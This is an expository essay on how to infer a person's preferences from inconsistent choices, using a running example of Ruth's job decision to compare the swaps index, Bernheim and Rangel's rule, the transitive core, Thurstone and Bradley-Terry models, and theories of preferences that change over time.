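The ranking x, y, z fits best by a wide margin. It places x above z, although Ruth took z all five times she chose between only those two. Placing z above x would reduce the mismatch by 0.05, but any ranking that does so must also place y above x or z above y, and each of these contradicts 45 answers. The method violates Arrow's condition that the order of two options should depend only on those two, because the order of x and z here depends on Ruth's choices involving y.

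The result also depends on how often somebody happened to ask each question. If the sister had asked about x and z 41 times instead of five, and Ruth had answered z every time, the best-fitting ranking would have been y, z, x, with the department post last instead of first.

If each pair is on offer equally often, Ruth's three mood rankings tie with a score of 4/9, where lower is better. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that exact ties almost never happen when the shares can take any value, but near-ties are a problem too. If good weeks made up 40 per cent of the record and the other two kinds 30 per cent each, the good-week ranking would win with a score of 0.40 against 0.47. Ruth's sister would then be choosing Ruth's career because of a few extra good weeks.

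### Two rules that leave some pairs unranked

Bernheim and Rangel instead allow the ranking to be incomplete. By their rule, x ranks above y if the person never picks y when x is available. A single choice of y over x leaves the two unranked, even if the person picked x over y every other time.

If Ruth has a fixed ranking in each mood and faces every menu in every mood, the rule requires unanimity, ranking one post above another only if she does so in all her moods. For the three moods above, it ranks no post above another. Its main attraction is that it never ranks what a person picked from a menu below anything else on that menu. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs. The swaps method lacks this property. Ruth took y from the full menu five times, yet the swaps ranking places x above y.

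The rule can produce a circular ranking if some menus are missing from the record. If Ruth had chosen only between pairs of posts, and her choices had always formed a circle, the rule would rank the three posts in a circle too. Her choice from the full menu of three would break the circle, because no other post could then rank above the one she picked.

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, proposes a rule that uses third options as a check. For each pair, the person either favours one option or, having picked each of them at some time, counts as indifferent. The transitive core then ranks x at least as high as y if, for every option w,

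w ≽ x implies w ≽ y, and y ≽ w implies x ≽ w.

For x to rank at least as high as y, anything at least as good as x must also be at least as good as y, and whenever y is at least as good as some option, x must be too. Nishimura shows that this is the only rule that meets six conditions, including that it never infers a preference the person has not shown and that it accepts any preference that is not part of a cycle.

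The transitive core works best when a person cannot tell similar options apart. Suppose Ruth doesn't notice differences in commuting time of less than ten minutes. She is indifferent between commutes of 20 and 27 minutes, and between 27 and 34, but she prefers 20 to 34. The core ranks 20 above 27 because she prefers 20 to 34 but is indifferent between 27 and 34. It ranks 27 above 34 because she prefers 20 to 34 but is indifferent between 20 and 27. Nishimura proves that the core recovers the whole order for such a person if the options form a continuous range more than twice as wide, in utility, as the smallest difference she notices.

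The three methods give strikingly different results for Ruth's 100 answers:

| Pair | Ruth's picks when both were available | Swaps | Bernheim and Rangel | Transitive core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x 45 times, y 5 times | x above y | unranked | y above x |
| y and z | y 50 times | y above z | y above z | unranked |
| x and z | z 5 times | x above z | z above x | unranked |

The two methods differ because they use different parts of the record. The swaps method uses every choice and how often Ruth made it. Bernheim and Rangel's rule uses only menus that contain both options, and it ranks one above the other only if no choice goes the other way. Under this rule, five answers put z above x because none goes against them, but 45 answers don't put x above y because at least one does.

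The transitive core also ignores frequency. Because Ruth has picked both x and y when she could have had either, she counts as indifferent between them, and z breaks the tie, since she favours y over z and z over x. (If only her answers about pairs counted, the record would be a plain circle and the core would rank nothing.)

Ruth's sister has to choose between x and y tonight. The swaps ranking implies that she should accept the department post, and the transitive core implies that she should turn it down. The core's answer is hard to defend because it treats a 45-to-5 split in Ruth's answers as a tie. Treating mixed answers as a tie makes sense when someone can't perceive a difference, but Ruth's are far from evenly mixed.

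### When the closest ranking is the true one

Suppose Ruth has a true ranking but sometimes makes mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps method finds that ranking if, for any two options, she picks the better one more often than the worse one, counting all the menus that contain both.

Any wrong ranking has at least one pair of neighbouring options in the wrong order. Swapping them changes the count only for choices where Ruth picked one while the other was available. She picked the better one more often in those cases, so the swap lowers the count. Repeating such swaps eventually produces the true ranking, which must therefore have the lowest count.

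Several common models of error meet the condition. Random utility models do if the errors for the options on a menu are independent and equally large on average. Models in which a person usually takes the best option but sometimes picks another at random also meet it, as do models in which choosing accurately takes effort. *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice* (Lu and Netzer, 2023) extends the result to shoppers who can buy any quantity of each good, under a stricter version of the condition. The stricter version does not hold for a shopper who always spends the whole budget but sometimes divides it at random.

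The record of 100 answers does not meet the condition for any ranking. Ruth picked x more often than y, y more often than z, and z more often than x, so whatever her true ranking is, she picked the worse option more often in at least one pair. Her sister therefore can't rely on the proof to conclude that x, y, z is right. If Ruth prefers x to z and errs less than half the time, independently on each occasion, her chance of picking z all five times is less than 1 in 32. Five errors would be more likely if all the answers came from the same bad week, so the sister should check when Ruth gave them.

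The swaps index also rests on assumptions about what makes one record more inconsistent than another. Apesteguia and Ballester show that, apart from the choice of unit, it is the only measure that satisfies seven axioms. Three are easy to accept: the measure is zero exactly when one ranking explains every choice, a small change in the record never makes it jump, and pooling two records never gives less inconsistency than their weighted average. Two are more technical: each record belongs with one particular ranking, and inconsistencies add up among records that belong with the same ranking. Another is that the order of options that are not on a menu does not affect how serious a mistake on that menu is.

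The last two axioms are more debatable. Neutrality requires that the names of the options make no difference. Disjoint composition requires that passing over two better options at once counts the same as passing over each of them on a separate occasion. Together with the other axioms, they imply that every better option a person passes over adds one to the count, whether it was slightly or far better. Picking the middle-ranked of 31 jams adds 15, while picking the wrong one of two careers adds one. Apesteguia and Ballester call the index a measure of welfare loss, but a record of choices doesn't show how large the losses were. They offer a variant for when the analyst has that information.

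An older measure, the Houtman–Maks index, satisfies all the axioms except disjoint composition. It is the share of choices one would have to discard to make the rest consistent. Every mistake counts the same, whether the agent picks the second-best option or the worst, so the index can miss the true ranking even when the swaps method would find it.

Apesteguia and Ballester compared the measures on data that Harbaugh, Krause and Berry had collected from 31 seven-year-olds, 42 eleven-year-olds and 55 twenty-one-year-olds. Each participant chose between bundles of two goods from 11 menus. Seventy of the 128 participants were fully consistent. Among the rest, the swaps index ordered people almost exactly as the Houtman–Maks index did (a rank correlation of 0.97), but the two indices ranked some people differently. Discarding two choices made one person's record consistent, but explaining those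 choices took five swaps. Another person made three inconsistent choices that took one swap each.

This was a test of how to measure inconsistency. It did not check the inferred rankings against anything else the participants said or did, so it does not show whether those rankings were correct.

### When the usual choice is the mistake

The recovery result fails when errors mostly go in one direction. Suppose Ruth would rather be in her pension scheme than out of it. Each year she has to fill in a form to join for that year, and there is only a 30 per cent chance that she notices it. Over many years she will be out of the scheme about 70 per cent of the time. Ranking "in" above "out" then conflicts with about 70 per cent of her choices, and the reverse ranking conflicts with about 30 per cent, so the swaps method picks the wrong ranking. More years of data would not help, because they would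 show the same pattern.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule does better if Ruth has joined at least once, because it then leaves the two options unranked. If she has never joined, it ranks "out" above "in". The chance that she never joins in ten years is about 3 per cent if she has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the form each year, and about 35 per cent if she has a 10 per cent chance. If she has ever joined, the transitive core counts her as indifferent, which is also wrong.

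Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge that their result does not cover people who overlook some options and choose the best of the rest. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is also unreliable in such cases. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, cite an example in which the rule gives different guidance from a model of limited attention.

Both methods allow for corrections. A variant of the swaps index lets the analyst weight pairs differently. The pension ranking is correct if choosing "out" over "in" counts less than three-sevenths as much as choosing "in" over "out". Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst exclude choices that are a poor guide to welfare, such as those from years in which Ruth never opened the envelope. Either way, the analyst must learn from another source which choices were mistakes.

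Wording can cause the same trouble. According to Lu and Netzer, the swaps method can recover the true preference when presentation affects choices, provided the effects average out across presentations. If Ruth's manager and her sister asked about the promotion equally often, the effects of their wordings might cancel. But if her manager asked 12 times and her sister once, the swaps method would rank her present post above the department post only because her manager asked more often.

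### A complete ranking or an incomplete one?

An incomplete ranking is useful only if it leaves few pairs open. Bouacida and Martin measured this with two sets of data: choices between payment plans by 102 students, and ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. All of the shoppers and 53 per cent of the students made circular choices. The researchers counted how many options on each menu had nothing ranked above them. For people with inconsistent choices, Bernheim and Rangel's rule left an average of 1.32 such options per menu in the student data and 1.31 in the grocery data. A stricter version of the transitive core, which never ranks two options if the person has picked each over the other, left 1.38 and 1.60. Both rules therefore came close to naming a single best option in most cases.

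These figures measure how precise the two rules are, not how often they are right. In the grocery data, which did not cover every possible menu, Bernheim and Rangel's rule also produced circular rankings for some shoppers, while the core never did.

A more serious problem is that Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks fewer pairs as the record grows. Once Ruth has faced every pair, a new answer can remove a ranking but never add one. Suppose she gives her less common answer to a pair 6 per cent of the time, about the lowest rate in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. After 50 answers about that pair, there is only a 5 per cent chance that they all agree. A sister who had listened to Ruth for years would therefore draw fewer conclusions than one who had asked her a few questions.

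Caliari, in *Behavioural welfare analysis and revealed preference* (2023), identifies this loss of detail as a weakness of some current methods and proposes a property that rules it out. In an experiment, participants answered a series of questions about delayed and risky outcomes, then reported their preferences among some of the options. Methods with the proposed property matched the reported preferences significantly better. There is little other evidence comparing inferred rankings with anything outside the choices themselves. The result is not conclusive, because reported preferences, like choices, can vary with wording and mood.

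A complete ranking has the opposite fault, since it can hide where the evidence is weak. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest trusting the ranking less when the swaps index is high. But the index is a single total for the whole record. Ruth's index is only 0.10, even though the ranking contradicts every direct choice she made between x and z.

A more useful summary would give, for each pair, the percentage of choices between the two options that the ranking contradicts. For Ruth, that is 10 per cent for x and y, none for y and z, and 100 per cent for x and z. Her sister could then rely on the ranking for the first two pairs and treat the third as unknown. The form covers only x and y, and Ruth favoured the department post in 45 of 50 answers. Before her sister ticks yes, she should find out how many of those 45 answers came after good weeks.

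## When can varying strengths of preference be averaged?

A ranking shows only that the department post is ahead of Ruth's present one. A 45-to-5 split in her answers seems to show that her preference is also fairly strong, because someone who barely favoured the department post would surely have changed her mind more often. The psychologist Louis Thurstone turned this idea into a method of measurement.

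The starting point of Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) is that people who compare the same two things repeatedly do not always give the same answer. Someone judging two samples of handwriting may prefer the first today and the second tomorrow. Thurstone supposed that each sample makes an impression that varies around a most common level, and that the person picks whichever makes the better impression at the time. In modern terms this is a random utility model. On any occasion, the utility of option A is

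U(A) = μ(A) + ε,

where μ(A) is its fixed average and ε is a random part that averages zero.

Suppose the random parts follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same standard deviation σ for every option, and are unrelated between options. The difference between two options then has a standard deviation of σ√2, and

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) ÷ σ√2 ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Options with equal averages each win half the time, and an option that is better by one σ wins 76 per cent of the time. Reading the formula backwards turns a percentage into a distance, with σ as the unit. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called this unit "frankly subjective".

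In another version of the model, the variation differs between options or is correlated between them. Thurstone's example of correlation is a judge in a generous mood, who finds both samples better than usual. The mood has little effect on the choice because it hardly changes the difference between the samples. Moods matter when they change the appeal of the options by different amounts, as Ruth's do.

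The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a simpler formula:

P(A over B) = e^u(A) ÷ (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

With two options and β = 1, this is the rule that designers of AI systems use to fit reward functions. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the rule usually gives much the same results as Thurstone's. The rule also makes odds multiply, so if the odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C, they are 28 to 3 for A over C.

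To fit either model, a statistician looks for the utilities that make the record most probable. That means maximising

Σ n(A, B) · log P(A over B),

where n(A, B) is how often the person picked A over B, and the sum runs over every pair in both orders. In the Bradley–Terry model, the best utilities make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If one option wins every time, no finite utility is high enough, so programs usually add a small penalty for extreme values. All this takes a lot of data. Ideally, Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, one observer would make several hundred judgments of each pair.

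### What a single scale predicts

Suppose a person picks A over B on 80 per cent of occasions and B over C on 70 per cent. In a normal distribution, these percentages correspond to z-scores of 0.84 and 0.52. Distances along a single scale add up, so the z-score for A over C is about 1.37, and the model predicts that the person will pick A over C 91 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives odds of 28 to 3, or 90 per cent.

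The observed figure may be lower, and how much lower matters:

| A chosen over C | What could produce it |
|---|---|
| about 91% | Thurstone's model with equal, unrelated variation |
| 80% or more | a single scale with variation of some other shape |
| 70% to 80% | normal variation that is unequal or correlated |
| 50% to 70% | a mixture of transitive rankings, or one very hard comparison |
| below 50% | none of these |

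The 80 per cent limit holds whenever the probability of a choice depends only on where the two options lie on one scale, because A is then further from C than from B. The 70 per cent limit holds for every normal random utility model, since *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) shows that it holds for a family that includes these models. This is because the average gap between A and C is the sum of the other two average gaps, while its standard deviation is at most the sum of the other two standard deviations. The ratio of average gap to standard deviation for A and C is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the ratios for the other two pairs.

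An observed 55 per cent would rule out a single scale of either kind, but it would not show that the person is irrational. She might rank the options A, B, C on 55 per cent of occasions, C, A, B on 25 per cent, B, C, A on 15 per cent and C, B, A on 5 per cent. These rankings are all transitive, and together they put A over B on exactly 80 per cent of occasions, B over C on 70 per cent and A over C on 55 per cent.

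Alternatively, her ranking might be fixed but A and C might be hard to compare. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses models that divide the gap in utility by the difficulty of the comparison, c(A, B):

P(A over B) = F( (u(A) − u(B)) ÷ c(A, B) )

Here F is an increasing function such as Φ. An observed 55 per cent is possible if comparing A with C is harder than the other two comparisons put together. Si gives a similar case from a snack experiment, where people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 per cent. A population whose members have different fixed rankings could produce these figures without any hard comparisons. A hard comparison could also produce 90, 90 and 60 per cent, but such a population could not, because these figures break the limit on mixtures from the previous section (0.9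 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1).

A computer can still fit a single scale to the 80, 70 and 55 per cent. With equal numbers of answers about each pair, the best Bradley–Terry utilities predict about 65, 55 and 70 per cent, so each prediction is wrong by about 15 percentage points. The three errors are the same size because each option's predicted wins must match its actual wins, so an error on one of its pairs has to cancel the error on the other. The utilities alone rank A first but don't show these errors.

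A small record may not justify any conclusion. If the person's true rate were about 68 per cent on all three pairs, 20 answers per pair would give results at least this uneven roughly one time in four. With 100 answers per pair, that would happen less than one time in a thousand.

### Choices alone do not reveal the average

Even when the fit is good, the fitted utilities may not be the averages of what the person felt on each occasion. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects choices but is missing from the data, such as the day of the week or who is answering. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited choices, with every pair of options equally common, ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins. This ranking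 matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden context adds independent variation with the same distribution to every option's utility, but otherwise the two can differ.

Suppose that after seven weeks in ten Ruth favours the department post by 1 point, and after the other three she favours her present post by 10. She picks the department post 70 per cent of the time, so the fitted model places it higher. But her average rating is higher for the present post, by 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 points. If she had favoured the present post by only 1 point in those three weeks, her choices would have been the same, but the department post would have had the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from choices alone, however many choices there are.

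Giving less weight to extreme feelings sometimes helps, since otherwise one rare but intense mood could outweigh all the others. But taking the average requires evidence of how strong the preferences are, such as ratings or the gambles described in the first section, as well as evidence of choices.

### An average that matches no actual day

Suppose Ruth rates an evening with company at +10 on half of her days and at −10 on the rest, and always rates an evening alone at 0. Her average rating for company is 0, the same as for someone who never cares either way. A friend who knew only the average would think Ruth was indifferent, even though she has a preference every day.

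The average is still the right figure for some decisions. If Ruth's sister has to book a year of dinners in advance, without knowing on which days Ruth will want company, each dinner is as likely to bring +10 as −10, so its expected utility is 0. If she can ask Ruth on the day, she can arrange company only when Ruth wants it. This is worth 10 on half of the days and 0 on the others, or 5 a day, and she would forgo that gain if she relied on the average.

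The department post is like the year of bookings, because Ruth cannot hold it only after good weeks. Averaging her ratings of the post makes sense if they reflect how good it would be for her in each mood. If a low rating after a bad week reflects only how the post looks to her when she is tired, there is less reason to include that rating in the average.

### Putting moods on one scale

Suppose A scores 10 and B scores 0 in one mood, while A scores 0 and B scores 2 in another. Adding the scores gives A 10 and B 2. But if the scores in each mood come from separate sets of gambles, their zero points and units are arbitrary. We could rescale them to run from 0 to 1 in each mood, and then A and B would tie at 1 each.

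*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* discusses the same problem for different people and for competing moral theories. It argues for rescaling each set of scores to have the same variance. With only two options, this also gives a tie. The tie breaks if we add an option C that scores 0 in the first mood and 1 in the second, even though C never beats B. Dividing each mood's scores by their standard deviation then puts A ahead of B by 2.12 in the first mood and B ahead of A by 2.45 in the second, so B wins. Rescaling each mood's scores to run from 0 to 1 still gives a tie between A and B, and the raw scores still favour A. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every acceptable way of rescaling can be affected by irrelevant options, unless one set of scores dictates the result.

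Rescaling is not neutral either. It treats every mood as equally important, even a mood in which Ruth hardly cares what happens.

The problem is easier for one person than for a group, because Ruth remembers all her moods and can compare them. Her sister could ask her to compare getting A instead of B for one day in the first mood with getting B instead of A for five days in the second. If Ruth finds these equally good, the raw scores of 10 and 2 are on a common scale. If one day in the first mood is worth only one day in the second, the rescaled scores are right. Her answer may depend on her mood at the time, so her sister should ask more than once. But even a rough answer is better than a rule that ignores how much each mood matters to her.

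### Which occasions the average includes

Suppose Ruth rates the department post at +6 after good weeks and −4 after bad ones, on a scale where her present post is 0. She tends to phone her sister when she is cheerful, so 12 of the 16 ratings her sister remembers come from good weeks. Those 16 ratings average +3.5. If bad weeks are twice as common as good ones, the average over Ruth's life is (6 − 4 − 4) ÷ 3, or about −0.7.

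The usual remedy is to average within each mood first and then weight the moods by how common they are. This requires a record of the mood behind each answer and enough answers from each mood. The sister also has to decide whether the weights should reflect Ruth's life so far or the life she would have in the new post, which data about past answers can't settle. Good weeks may have made up a third of the past year, but the new post's longer hours could make them rarer.

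The choice of questions also affects the utilities if no single scale fits the preferences. In the earlier example, asking only about A and B and about B and C would lead to the prediction that A beats C 90 per cent of the time. Asking about all three pairs equally would give 70 per cent, and asking only about A and C would give 55 per cent. If a single scale does fit, asking about some pairs more often makes the utilities more precise without shifting them.

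### Mean, median, most common answer or full distribution

In Thurstone's model the mean, median and most common value are the same, because a normal distribution is symmetrical with a single peak. They can differ in a real record. Suppose that on nine occasions Ruth rates the department post, compared with staying where she is, at −2, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 5 and 12.

| Summary | Result | What it loses |
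|---|---|---|
| Mean | +2 | how much the ratings differ |
| Median | +1 | how strong the ratings on either side are |
| Most common answer | −2 | the other six ratings |
| Full distribution | all nine ratings | a single answer |

Of the three single figures, only the mean takes full account of strength, so it depends most on a common scale. One extreme rating can also dominate it. Without the 12, Ruth's mean would be 0.75.

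The median would be the same if the 12 were 1,200. This protects it against a single outburst, but would also hide a rare mood in which the job was unbearable. The median difference between two posts is positive whenever Ruth favours the first on most occasions, so comparing posts this way amounts to majority voting. With the three equally common moods from the previous section, it produces the same circle of preferences.

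The most common answer is at least one that Ruth actually gave, and it works well if she has one settled view and occasional lapses. But here she gave it on only a third of the occasions. It also depends on rounding. If she had said −2.1, −2 and −1.9, no answer would have been more common than any other.

A full distribution avoids these losses, and Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to estimate each option's distribution from choices. They tested it on simulated options with average utilities from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility always equaled its average. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the average or zero, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. The standard method followed the Borda count, which puts these top options in the middle of the ranking. The new method correctly showed that their utilities varied widely.

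Separate distributions for each option still don't show how the ratings vary together. Suppose Ruth rates both company and solitude at +10 on half of her days and −10 on the others. If the good days for both coincide, she is indifferent between them every day. If they alternate, she prefers one by 20 points every day. The two distributions are the same in both cases. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) makes a similar objection about data from many people, that the method doesn't record which answers came from the same person. Keeping Ruth's ratings from each occasion together solves this problem. Her sister would then know everything Ruth had said, but would still have to tick one box.

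### Noise or a missed pattern?

The remaining variation can fairly be called noise if nothing one could know about the occasion helps to predict it and the error in one answer is unrelated to the error in the next. Fitting a model does not test these conditions. For example, each of Ruth's three posts wins half of its comparisons across her three moods, so a Bradley–Terry model gives them equal utilities and assigns each a 50% chance of winning any comparison, even though anyone who knew her mood could predict every answer.

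*The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* found the link between difficulty and inconsistency that random utility models predict, but difficulty explained only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in inconsistency. This weak link does not prove that a pattern is missing, because random errors on single occasions are hard to predict from anything.

Tests on individuals can sometimes distinguish shifting preferences from errors. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, reanalysed the choices of 30 people, each of whom had chosen 20 times between the gambles in each of ten pairs. One model assumed that people's preferences shift between transitive rankings and that they always choose what they prefer at the time. Another assumed one fixed transitive ranking and occasional errors. The shifting model was best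 for six people and the fixed one for eight. Models that allow intransitive preferences fitted another seven better than either, and nine could not be classified even with 200 choices each. The distinction matters because the summary is meant to represent shifts in preference but exclude errors.

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, ran 129 such tests on 43 people choosing among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. In 124 of them, a mixture of transitive rankings could explain the choices. Only about 5 per cent of all possible sets of percentages meet this standard, so the result is not trivial. Many of those sets are also compatible with one fixed ranking and some errors, however, so it does not show that people's rankings really shifted. (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language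 Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, apply similar tests to language models.)

Averaging Ruth's 45-to-5 split would hide a pattern. All 45 answers for the department post came when her sister mentioned only two posts, and all five answers for the present post came when the part-time post was also on offer. No random utility model in which the utilities vary in the same way for both questions can explain this. The present post can be the best of the three only when it also beats the department post, so adding a third post cannot make Ruth more likely to choose it. If the menu made no difference, all five answers for the present post would coincide with the five three-post questions by chance about once in two million times.

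If the part-time post made the present one look like a sensible compromise, the five answers matter little tonight, because the form offers only two posts. But if Ruth's sister mentioned the part-time post only after bad weeks, those answers may be the only ones she has from Ruth in that mood.

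## How should preferences held at different times be weighed?

Averaging over Ruth's moods makes sense because each mood comes back, but her preferences at 28 have not come back, and the department post could change her again. Even the moral judgements in the kidney study seemed to drift within days, and Ruth would hold the post for years. After a while in charge, she might care about the department or miss her evenings more than she now expects.

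Philosophers have defended four main views about which preferences should count:

- Only the preferences the person has when she chooses count.
- Later preferences correct earlier ones, so the latest count.
- Each preference counts for the time at which the person has it.
- Preferences from all times count, with weights.

Decision theorists usually advise acting on present preferences, but someone who does so at every moment can end up with what she wants least. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) describes taking a break from work. His first choice is to spend five minutes on social media, his second is to spend none, and his last is to spend thirty. But once he has logged on, he will want thirty. If he acts on his current preference each time, he gets the outcome he ranked last beforehand and will rank last again afterwards. If he foresees this, he can settle for his second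 choice and stay off altogether. He could also plan to log off after five minutes and stick to the plan whatever he then wants. Pettigrew objects that if people always had to stick to such plans, a plan for a whole life would bind them permanently to the preferences they had when they made it. If Ruth had planned at 28 to work extra shifts all her life, for example, she would have to keep working them whatever she later wanted.

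### Desires a person no longer has

When Derek Parfit was young, he very much wanted to become a poet, and this desire did not depend on his still having it later. Franklin-Hall (2024) recounts in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that after Parfit had lost all interest in writing poems, he could not believe that his old desire could give him a reason to write them.

Richard Brandt used cases in which desires change to argue against the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, a theory he had once defended. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, explains the objection with a man who wants, all his life, to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party. A week before the party, his taste changes to easy listening. If he has wanted rock and roll for thirty years and we add up his desires week by week until the party, the total is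 about 1,560 weeks to one in favour of music he no longer wants to hear. Franklin-Hall points out that, on this method, it would be imprudent not to keep track of how long you have wanted something.

Counting only what someone wants now would also be a mistake. In another of Heathwood's cases, a man wants pushpin (a simple game) today, but from tomorrow he will want poetry for the rest of his life. Giving him pushpin for life instead of poetry would not benefit him. Some philosophers count only the desires a person would have if fully informed, in the hope that these never change. Heathwood replies that a fully informed person could change her mind too.

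Heathwood's solution is to count a desire only if the person gets the thing while she wants it. The man should then have easy listening at his party, because he will want it on the day, and the other man should have poetry. Past desires matter only as evidence of what someone wants now or will want later. On this view, Ruth's enthusiasm for work at 28 is at most a clue to how she would feel about running the department.

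### When the choice changes the preferences

Heathwood's rule is easy to apply when a person's later preferences will be the same whatever she chooses. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone whose later preferences depend on her choice. She knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single.

Bykvist argues that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant. What matters is how she would feel about married life while married and about single life while single. Suppose her ratings would be as follows, on a common scale:

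| | Her rating of married life | Her rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 3 | 6 |
| If she stays single | 9 | 4 |

Bykvist's rule compares the 3 with the 4, so she should stay single. But then she will rate the marriage she turned down at 9. *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010) argues that such cases threaten to make two plausible claims conflict: that a person's desires determine what is good for her, and that she ought to prefer whichever option is better for her. If we judge each life in the table by how she feels about it while living it, single life is better for her, yet while single she prefers marriage. If we swap the 3 and the 4, marriage becomes better for her, but while married she prefers being single.

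Going by later feelings also favours any option that would make a person easy to please. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines Paul, an artist choosing between art school and business school. Business school would make him a successful banker who cares about competing and no longer appreciates art. On a scale from 0 to 1, Paul as an artist rates the life of a struggling artist at 0.8 and the life of a successful banker with a banker's preferences at 0.3. If he became that banker, he would rate his life at 1.

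Paul should go to business school if he judges each life by the preferences he would have in it (1 against 0.8), but to art school if he judges both lives by his present preferences (0.8 against 0.3). Voorhoeve finds serious faults in both methods. The first neglects Paul's interest in shaping what he will care about. The second would judge Paul's life as a banker, years later, by standards he no longer accepts. Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different outlooks all recognise as valuable. Such a list might suit a government that has to treat citizens fairly, but it would not summarise what Paul himself prefers.

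### A person as a group of selves

One could argue that nothing fundamental changes in these cases. A constant preference might produce different choices in different circumstances, as with Stigler and Becker's music listener. Pettigrew's example is someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a steam train at ninety because she always prefers whatever gives her the most physical pleasure. He doubts that this explanation works for becoming a parent. It is unclear what constant preference would count against having a child beforehand and in favour of it afterwards.

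Pettigrew spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, and then wrote a book about such decisions. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) is his own summary of it. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self has the power to decide, but it decides on behalf of the whole group. If self i gives outcome o the utility uᵢ(o), the group's utility for o is

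U(o) = Σ wᵢ · uᵢ(o),

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

Suppose that adopting a child scores −4 for a person's present self and +6 for the self she would become as a parent, and that not adopting scores 0 for both. If the present self has weight w and the later self has the rest, adopting scores

−4w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 10w.

The score is above zero if her present self's weight, w, is less than 0.6. With equal weights, the score is +1 and she should adopt. If her present self has a weight of 0.7, the score is −1 and she should not. It can therefore be rational for her to adopt a child she does not currently want.

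She may not be sure that parenthood would change her. Pettigrew combines the group's utilities with the person's current estimates of how likely each outcome is. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that her later self would rate adoption at +6 and a 20 per cent chance that her later self would still rate it at −4. The average is +4, so she should adopt only if her present self's weight is below 0.5.

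The result then depends on the weights. According to Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew's theory of rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1. In the second part of the book, he discusses which weights are reasonable. He gives more weight to selves psychologically closer to the present one, meaning that they share more of its memories and values. This protects people from alienation and from dropping their values whenever others would be easier to satisfy, so it also partly addresses the worry about becoming easy to please.

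Past selves get some weight if the present self justly benefits from their sacrifices. Ruth at 28 gave up her free time for extra shifts, and the experience she gained is probably one reason she could get the department post. If she made that sacrifice for her career, Pettigrew's view gives her sister some reason to consider what the younger Ruth wanted.

Burri objects that the theory gives little practical guidance. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Fernando can irrevocably join a pension scheme that will give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to join now, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should join, and psychological closeness to his present self supports this. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer to give to charity once she retires. By the same reasoning,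 she should choose the portraits.

Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her retired self, whose values are morally better. Pettigrew could allow for this, because he never meant his list of considerations to be complete. But with enough considerations of this kind, one can find weights to support almost any choice. Pettigrew accepts that rationality alone only loosely constrains the weights, but replies that some weights are still more reasonable than others. Burri agrees, and doubts that any decision theory can do much better.

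The formula is most useful when the utilities are far apart. If the later self's score were +60 instead of +6, she should adopt unless her present self's weight was above about 0.94, so she would need only a rough idea of the weights. It is less useful when she can't estimate the later score. L. A. Paul and Sarah Moss object that people cannot adequately predict how such an experience would change what they value. Assigning probabilities, as in the 80 per cent example, helps only if she has some basis for them. The scores also have to be on a common scale, which is harder to establish for selves decades apart than for moods that return every few weeks.

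### Values lost to dementia

Ruth can still explain why work came first at 28, but people with dementia sometimes lose this ability. Franklin-Hall imagines Mr Amato, who lives fairly contentedly in a care home but walks around half-dressed. The staff don't worry about it because he doesn't mind, although he used to regard privacy and propriety as essential to a dignified life. Ms Bell, who still lives at home, happily gives away heirlooms she once cared about keeping in the family.

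Rebecca Dresser argues that patients' interests depend on the capacities they have now. She thinks it is nonsense to claim that privacy affects the well-being of people too severely impaired to care about it. Ronald Dworkin and Agnieszka Jaworska think that former values can count again, but only after a person has lost a particular capacity, which for Dworkin is a sense of one's life as a whole and for Jaworska, in her later work, is the capacity to care about anything.

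On Jaworska's view, Ms Bell's old wish about the heirlooms does not matter when she is 85, because she still cares about making her neighbours happy. If by 88 she can no longer care about anything, the wish matters again. Franklin-Hall finds this strange. He thinks whether an old value counts should depend on the person's current relation to that value, regardless of what else she still cares about.

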